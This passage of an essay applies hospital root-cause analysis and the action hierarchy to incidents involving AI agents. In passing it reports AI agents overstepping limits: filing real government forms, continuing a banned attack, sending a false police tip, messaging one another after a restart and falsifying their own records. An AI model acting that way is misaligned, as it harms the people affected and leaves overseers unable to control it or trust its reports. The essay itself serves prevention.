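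That last number is probably too high. If about 23 of the 100 incidents happened at work, the same share as in the whole database, kappas of 0.66 and 0.85 correspond to agreement on roughly 88 and 95 of the 100. The new prompt therefore fixed about seven answers, and the researchers tested it on the same incidents whose errors they had just studied. Testing it on another 100 incidents would have shown whether the improvement carried over.

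For the harder question of whether a trait of the AI had led to the incident, the two researchers read the model's answers and recorded whether they agreed. Kappa was 0.87 between the researchers and 0.90 between them and the model. This is a weaker check than classifying the incidents independently, because people easily go along with a plausible answer they have already seen. The researchers and the model also relied on the same news stories, so if the reporter had missed a cause, they would all miss it and kappa would not fall.

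Reporters are especially likely to miss workarounds and incentives. They usually hear about an incident because somebody got hurt, and they ask what went wrong that day. A shortcut that staff have taken for years isn't news, and staff have good reasons to keep quiet about it. Evidence of incentives is mostly in internal documents. The Financial Times could report Amazon's adoption target only because employees were willing to talk, whereas a company's statement about user error is available to every journalist. Sidhu and colleagues list the organisational records an investigator needs, including records of who had to approve a change and how staff could escalate a concern, but news stories seldom contain any of this information.

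Slow harms are easy to miss too. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues found that an excessively polite AI played a part in only 0.4 percent of the tasks where they saw a mismatch. They warn that this figure should not reassure readers, because flattery can do serious damage that surfaces slowly and may never make the news.

Some invented numbers show how little the silence of a news story proves. Suppose workarounds contribute to 40 percent of incidents, and reporters mention them in one out of five of those cases. Anyone counting from the press would find workarounds in 8 percent of incidents. For an incident whose coverage mentions no workaround, the chance that there was one is still

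(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 35 percent.

Reading the coverage has barely changed the starting figure of 40 percent. A database built from news can still help identify which kinds of technical failure occur, but it is poor evidence that technical failures are more common than organisational ones.

### Making judgements easier to check

Trying to be fair doesn't remove hindsight bias, so investigators need procedures that limit it. An easy one is to write down rival hypotheses before the interviews begin, just as before a rerun. At least one should concern people's adaptations, one the optimisation target and one the organisation, so that the findings don't depend on the team's favourite method. It may also help to write a short account of how the same situation could have ended harmlessly. Fischhoff suggests that people who know an outcome struggle to imagine any other, though the experiments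 didn't test this remedy.

Two analysts can also work through the evidence separately and compare their lists of causes only when both have finished. This roughly doubles the work, so a small team might do it only for the most important part of the timeline. The disagreements are the most useful result because they show the team which rerun to do next, for example when one analyst blames an unclear instruction and the other blames the model's training. If the analysts talk first, the more senior one's opinion may well become the finding, and nobody will know they disagreed.

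The most direct remedy is to withhold the outcome from reviewers. To judge whether OpenAI should have launched its GPT-4o update, an investigator could give outside reviewers the test results and the testers' comments, without naming the model or revealing what happened next. The investigator should mix in files from several launches that went well. If most reviewers would have approved the update, blaming the managers who approved it is probably unfair, and the company should change what its tests measure.

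Blinding reviewers to the outcome can fail if the person who prepares the file picks out the documents that now look important. A fixed rule is better, such as including everything the managers received in the two weeks before the launch. Blinding also won't work for a famous incident, because reviewers will recognise it. It suits judgements about whether a decision was reasonable, but not the search for causes, which has to start from what happened.

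Finally, investigators can state how confident they are in each cause. Someone working from the public record of the Kiro outage might estimate a 95 percent chance that the broad permissions were a cause, 70 percent for the missing approval and 15 percent for the adoption target. These figures don't have to add up to 100, because an incident can have several causes. They are rough personal judgements, but they are more informative than a list that presents all three as "contributing factors". If Amazon ever released its internal post-mortem, readers could check the estimates against it.

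## From causes to corrective action

After one hospital implanted a wrong lens, it introduced training, a poster and a new protocol, but these didn't stop it from implanting a second. Hospitals have a tool called the action hierarchy for ranking such remedies.

### The action hierarchy

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, developed the hierarchy in 2001. It was modelled on a ranking that other industries had used for decades to protect workers. The version in IHI's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a 2015 guideline (IHI is the Institute for Healthcare Improvement), has three levels:

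- Stronger actions change the building, the equipment or the process, or get leaders directly involved. One example is tubing that physically can't connect to the wrong device.
- Intermediate actions make mistakes less likely but still need people to respond. They include checklists, software alerts, extra staff at busy times and practice in a simulator.
- Weaker actions are training, warnings, new policies and double checks.

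The ranking depends on how much each action relies on people remembering to do the right thing. If a well-trained nurse makes a mistake in ordinary conditions, another nurse can make it too. Retraining the first nurse won't prevent that, and in a few years many of the staff will be new. A connector that fits only one socket prevents wrong connections no matter who uses it. IHI therefore asks for at least one stronger or intermediate action from every review. *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions*, from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, describes weaker actions as often necessary but unlikely to be enough alone.

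This reasoning is convincing, but the direct evidence is thin. Researchers often use the hierarchy to grade recommendations, and *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) did so for Hong Kong's public hospitals. Such studies assume the ranking is right and don't test it. The guideline lists barcodes for giving medicines as a stronger action, although Koppel and colleagues found many workarounds to them. A fix that gets in the way of the work can become much less effective, so it helps to ask how a tired nurse would get past it.

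Investigators can apply the same ranking to fixes for AI agents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department during testing. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found the real form online when the copy failed to load. A weaker fix would be to instruct the model never to submit real forms. An intermediate one would alert a person whenever the model opened a government website. A stronger one would block every site except the practice copy.

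Instructions to a model are weak for much the same reason that memos to staff are. Mythos 5, for example, sometimes continued its attack despite an explicit ban. The comparison works less well for training, because trained nurses leave, while every copy of a retrained model keeps what it learned. But what the model learned may not carry over to unfamiliar situations, and developers can find that out only by testing.

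### What hospitals do in practice

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 root-cause analyses from eight years at a large academic hospital. Only 106 of them proposed solutions, for a total of 731. Training was the most common at 20 percent, followed by process changes (19.6 percent) and reinforcing existing policy (15.2 percent). Several types of event happened again during those years after the hospital had analysed them. A large hospital would see some repeats even if its fixes had made each type rarer, so the repeats suggest that the fixes failed but don't prove it.

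*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) covers all 227 analyses of the most serious events in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, between 2010 and 2015. An expert graded 8 percent of the 1,137 recommendations as strong, 44 percent as medium and 48 percent as weak. Only about 91 recommendations were strong, so well over half of the analyses can't have contained any.

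Hospitals also carry out only some of what analysts recommend, between 45 and 70 percent according to estimates cited by Peerally and colleagues. At those rates, Victoria's 227 analyses would have led to between 41 and 64 strong changes, and probably fewer, because strong actions tend to cost more. In *What are the experiences of team members involved in root cause analysis?*, a 2023 interview study, one participant was disappointed that "gold standard" recommendations sometimes proved impractical. Another compared the work to a "revolving wheel" because the same problems kept recurring.

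Whether any of this reduces harm is still unclear. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care*, a 2023 review of 11 studies, found none with comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. In one of the 11, local managers rated 277 actions that their hospitals had carried out. They judged 84 percent to have made things "better" or "much better", and none to have made things worse. It is hard to believe that none of the 277 did, and the managers may well have been rating their own work.

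The number of reported events doesn't reliably show whether corrective action worked, because a hospital that gets better at noticing errors will report more of them. *Prioritising recommendations following analyses of adverse events in healthcare* (2020) argues for tracking whether similar events recur. It points out that 60 cases of surgery on the wrong part of the body were reported in the Netherlands between 2014 and 2016, despite earlier analyses of such errors. Those analyses didn't eliminate the problem, but the figure doesn't show whether they made it rarer.

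### England's new framework

England's National Health Service (NHS) used to require an investigation of every incident it classed as serious. Patient Safety Learning's *Root cause analysis why we need to change the focus* counts nearly 62,500 incidents of at least moderate harm in 2018, or about 170 a day, and says most would have needed a root-cause analysis. It describes safety teams as "drowning" in reports.

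In 2022 NHS England published a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. Each organisation now plans which kinds of incident to investigate in depth, based on where it expects to learn most. For the rest it can use quicker methods, such as an after-action review, in which the people involved compare what they expected with what happened. Some events still require a full investigation, including deaths probably due to problems in care. Investigators look at the whole system of work and leave blame and liability to employers, regulators and courts.

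Doing fewer investigations properly seems better than doing thousands in a hurry. But a hospital that chooses what to investigate could avoid embarrassing topics.

*Have we gone too far away from looking for individual causes* (Walker, 2026) raises another concern, that individuals now escape responsibility, in connection with people who harm patients deliberately. The concern is fair, because an investigator who assumes that everyone's actions made sense may be slow to suspect a colleague who meant harm. The new approach can borrow a solution from the older one, in which IHI advises hospitals to define blameworthy events in advance and deal with them separately. An AI company could do the same. An engineer who turns off a monitor to hide something needs a disciplinary inquiry, but if the engineer turned it off because it kept crashing, the company should fix the monitor.

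### Matching the fix to the cause

If people are working around an obstacle, the organisation should remove the obstacle before it bans the workaround. Otherwise staff will probably find another, perhaps one that is harder to see. Suppose engineers approve 150 requests a day from a coding agent without reading them, and their company orders them to spend 30 seconds on each. That would take 75 minutes a day, and most of them would soon go back to approving requests unread. If the agent asked only about the ten irreversible actions, reading the requests would take five minutes. In the hierarchy, removing unnecessary steps is a stronger action and the order to read is a weaker one.

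If the system was optimising the wrong target, developers can change it, but they then need to watch for ways the new target differs from the real goal. Predicting chronic illnesses instead of costs made the health-cost model fairer. But people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded illnesses, so the new label could still understate their needs. Clinics would also have a reason to record more diagnoses if that helped their patients get a place on the care programme. It helps to check the model regularly against a measure, such as blood test results, that isn't used to train it or to set anyone's bonus.

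If an incentive contributed, the organisation can change the reward. At naviHealth, a limit looser than 1 percent would have eased the pressure on case managers, and taking the forecast out of their appraisals would have removed it. If leaders want to keep the reward, they can give somebody the power to stop the work. That person's pay shouldn't depend on the work going ahead, and a deputy needs the same power in their absence.

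Here is how some fixes from earlier incidents fit the hierarchy, although placing them takes some judgement because it was designed for hospitals:

| Fix | Strength |
|---|---|
| Tempe replaced the path-like bricks with rocks | Stronger: a physical change |
| Researchers gave the health-cost model a new label | Stronger: it changes every score automatically |
| Tesla suspended Autosteer for drivers who kept failing its checks | Stronger: the car enforces the rule |
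| Uber put a second person back in each test car | Intermediate: extra staff |
| OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy | Intermediate: a checklist item before launch |
| Tesla made its alerts more prominent | Weaker: a warning |
| Amazon required peer review of access to live systems | Weaker: a double check |

The action in the last row could be stronger. IHI rates having a second nurse only review a colleague's dose calculation as a weaker action, and having two nurses calculate the dose independently as an intermediate one. Amazon's reviewers could similarly decide what access a task needs before they see what the engineer requested. A system that prevents any agent from deleting a live environment would be stronger still.

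### Checking that the fix worked

IHI says each action should have a completion date and one named person in charge, with the authority and resources to complete it. It warns against assigning an action to a committee, because then no individual is accountable. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from an American society for hospital risk managers, also recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the last analysis meeting and audits to confirm that staff have kept to the change for 12 to 18 months.

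Each action also needs a measure. A process measure shows whether people made the change, and an outcome measure shows whether it helped. If a hospital wants staff to use more hand gel, it could observe 100 patient encounters over a week and expect staff to use gel in 95 of them. The outcome measure might be a 20 percent fall in infections that staff pass on by touch. Tesla's figure of nearly 99 percent of recalled cars updated is a process measure.

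Outcome measures are slow when the harm is rare. If an event happens on average λ times a year and the fix does nothing, the chance of a clean record over *t* years is roughly

e^(−λ*t*).

Even if a corrective action has no effect, a type of incident that happens once a year on average has a 37 percent chance of not occurring in the first year afterwards. The chance of it not occurring for three years is 5 percent.

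Tracking near misses shows sooner whether a corrective action has worked. IHI estimates that they are 10 to 300 times as common as the harm they precede. If there were one accident and ten near misses a year before the change, less than four months without a near miss would be as informative as three years without an accident.

Few fixes stop every near miss, though, and a partial improvement is harder to confirm. If the count falls from 20 in one year to 10 in the next, an approximate 95 percent interval for the drop is

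(20 − 10) ± 1.96 × √(20 + 10) ≈ 10 ± 11,

which just includes no change at all. Organisations also tend to act after an unusually bad period, so the numbers may well have improved anyway.

The count can also fall because incidents go unnoticed. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected it only in late September, so anyone who checked its records in August would have seen nothing wrong. An organisation can test its detection by planting a few harmless near misses and counting how many its staff report.

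Developers of an AI system can also repeat the test that exposed the fault. They should run it on both the old and new versions. If the old version no longer fails, the rebuilt test is missing whatever triggered the failure, and a clean result for the new version is little evidence that the fix worked. If the old version misbehaved in 13 percent of runs, 22 clean runs of the new one would make it unlikely that the fix did nothing. Showing that the new version's rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 clean runs.

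Some of those runs should use situations that nobody looked at while designing the fix. Otherwise the developers may have taught the model only to pass one test. If the company then adds the new situations to the model's training, it will need another set for the next check.

### What AI developers are now advised to do

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI.) It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and in doing so compromises limits its operator had set. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. An attack through hidden instructions,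 such as EchoLeak, would not count, because somebody told the agent to misbehave.

The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Much of the technical advice would count as stronger action. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to give agents only the access their task needs, to discard computing infrastructure after one use and, where possible, to list the sites an agent may visit and block the rest. That last measure would have stopped the visa applications. The agencies also tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Hospitals likewise assume that human error will happen and design for it.

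Under the recovery practice, developers should verify and strengthen their containment before they let agents resume. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows why, since agents were leaving one another messages again within a day. A trial run on an isolated copy might have shown that they could still do this.

According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls for root-cause analysis, after-action reports and logs that resist tampering. Such logs would have helped with the agents that falsified their own records.

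Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports a further recommendation that executives hear the risks and then personally take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. This resembles the direct involvement of leaders that hospitals class as a stronger action.

Another corrective action is to avoid relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain agents. This will be difficult. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because there is too much data for people to read. Companies could still have people check a random sample, and technical barriers such as a blocked network connection work without any monitor.

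None of the ten practices' headings mentions targets, deadlines or pay. An executive who has to approve a restart may also have promised customers a launch date, and the guidance can't make that person choose caution.

### Why findings about incentives seldom become actions

The people who commission an inquiry often set the incentives that it might criticise. A team at AWS could easily recommend narrower permissions for Kiro, but recommending that a senior vice president drop a target is much more awkward. A team that expects a refusal may leave that recommendation out of the report, even if nobody interferes. Peerally and colleagues warn that an analysis can then become a ritual that mainly lets the organisation claim it has done something.

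Fear of lawsuits discourages candour in general, and especially about incentives, because "we rewarded people for skipping checks" would sound far worse in court than "an access role was misconfigured".

IHI tells teams to recommend the most effective actions they can think of, without censoring themselves. It also says a top manager, preferably the chief executive, should approve or reject each recommendation and explain any rejection in writing. This at least leaves a record for the next investigator, but it also lets executives rule on criticism of their own decisions, so rejected recommendations about incentives should go to the board as well. The NTSB goes further by publishing its recommendations and tracking whether recipients have acted, though it can't force anyone to follow them.

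Leaders can have good reasons to refuse to change an incentive. Evidence about incentives is usually weaker than evidence about permissions or software, and changing a company-wide target affects far more people than changing one access role. If investigators estimate a 15 percent chance that an adoption target contributed to an outage, an executive would be right not to abolish the target on that basis alone.

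A trial would be a sensible response to that uncertainty. The company could drop the target for a random half of its teams for six months and compare their serious incidents with those of the other half. The trial would cost little, and the company could reverse it.

Investigators also need to word a recommendation specifically enough that an executive can accept or refuse it, for example: "From 1 March, managers in these twenty teams stop tracking weekly AI use; the head of engineering reports on incidents in September." A recommendation to "strengthen the safety culture" has no owner or date, and nobody could tell whether it had been carried out.
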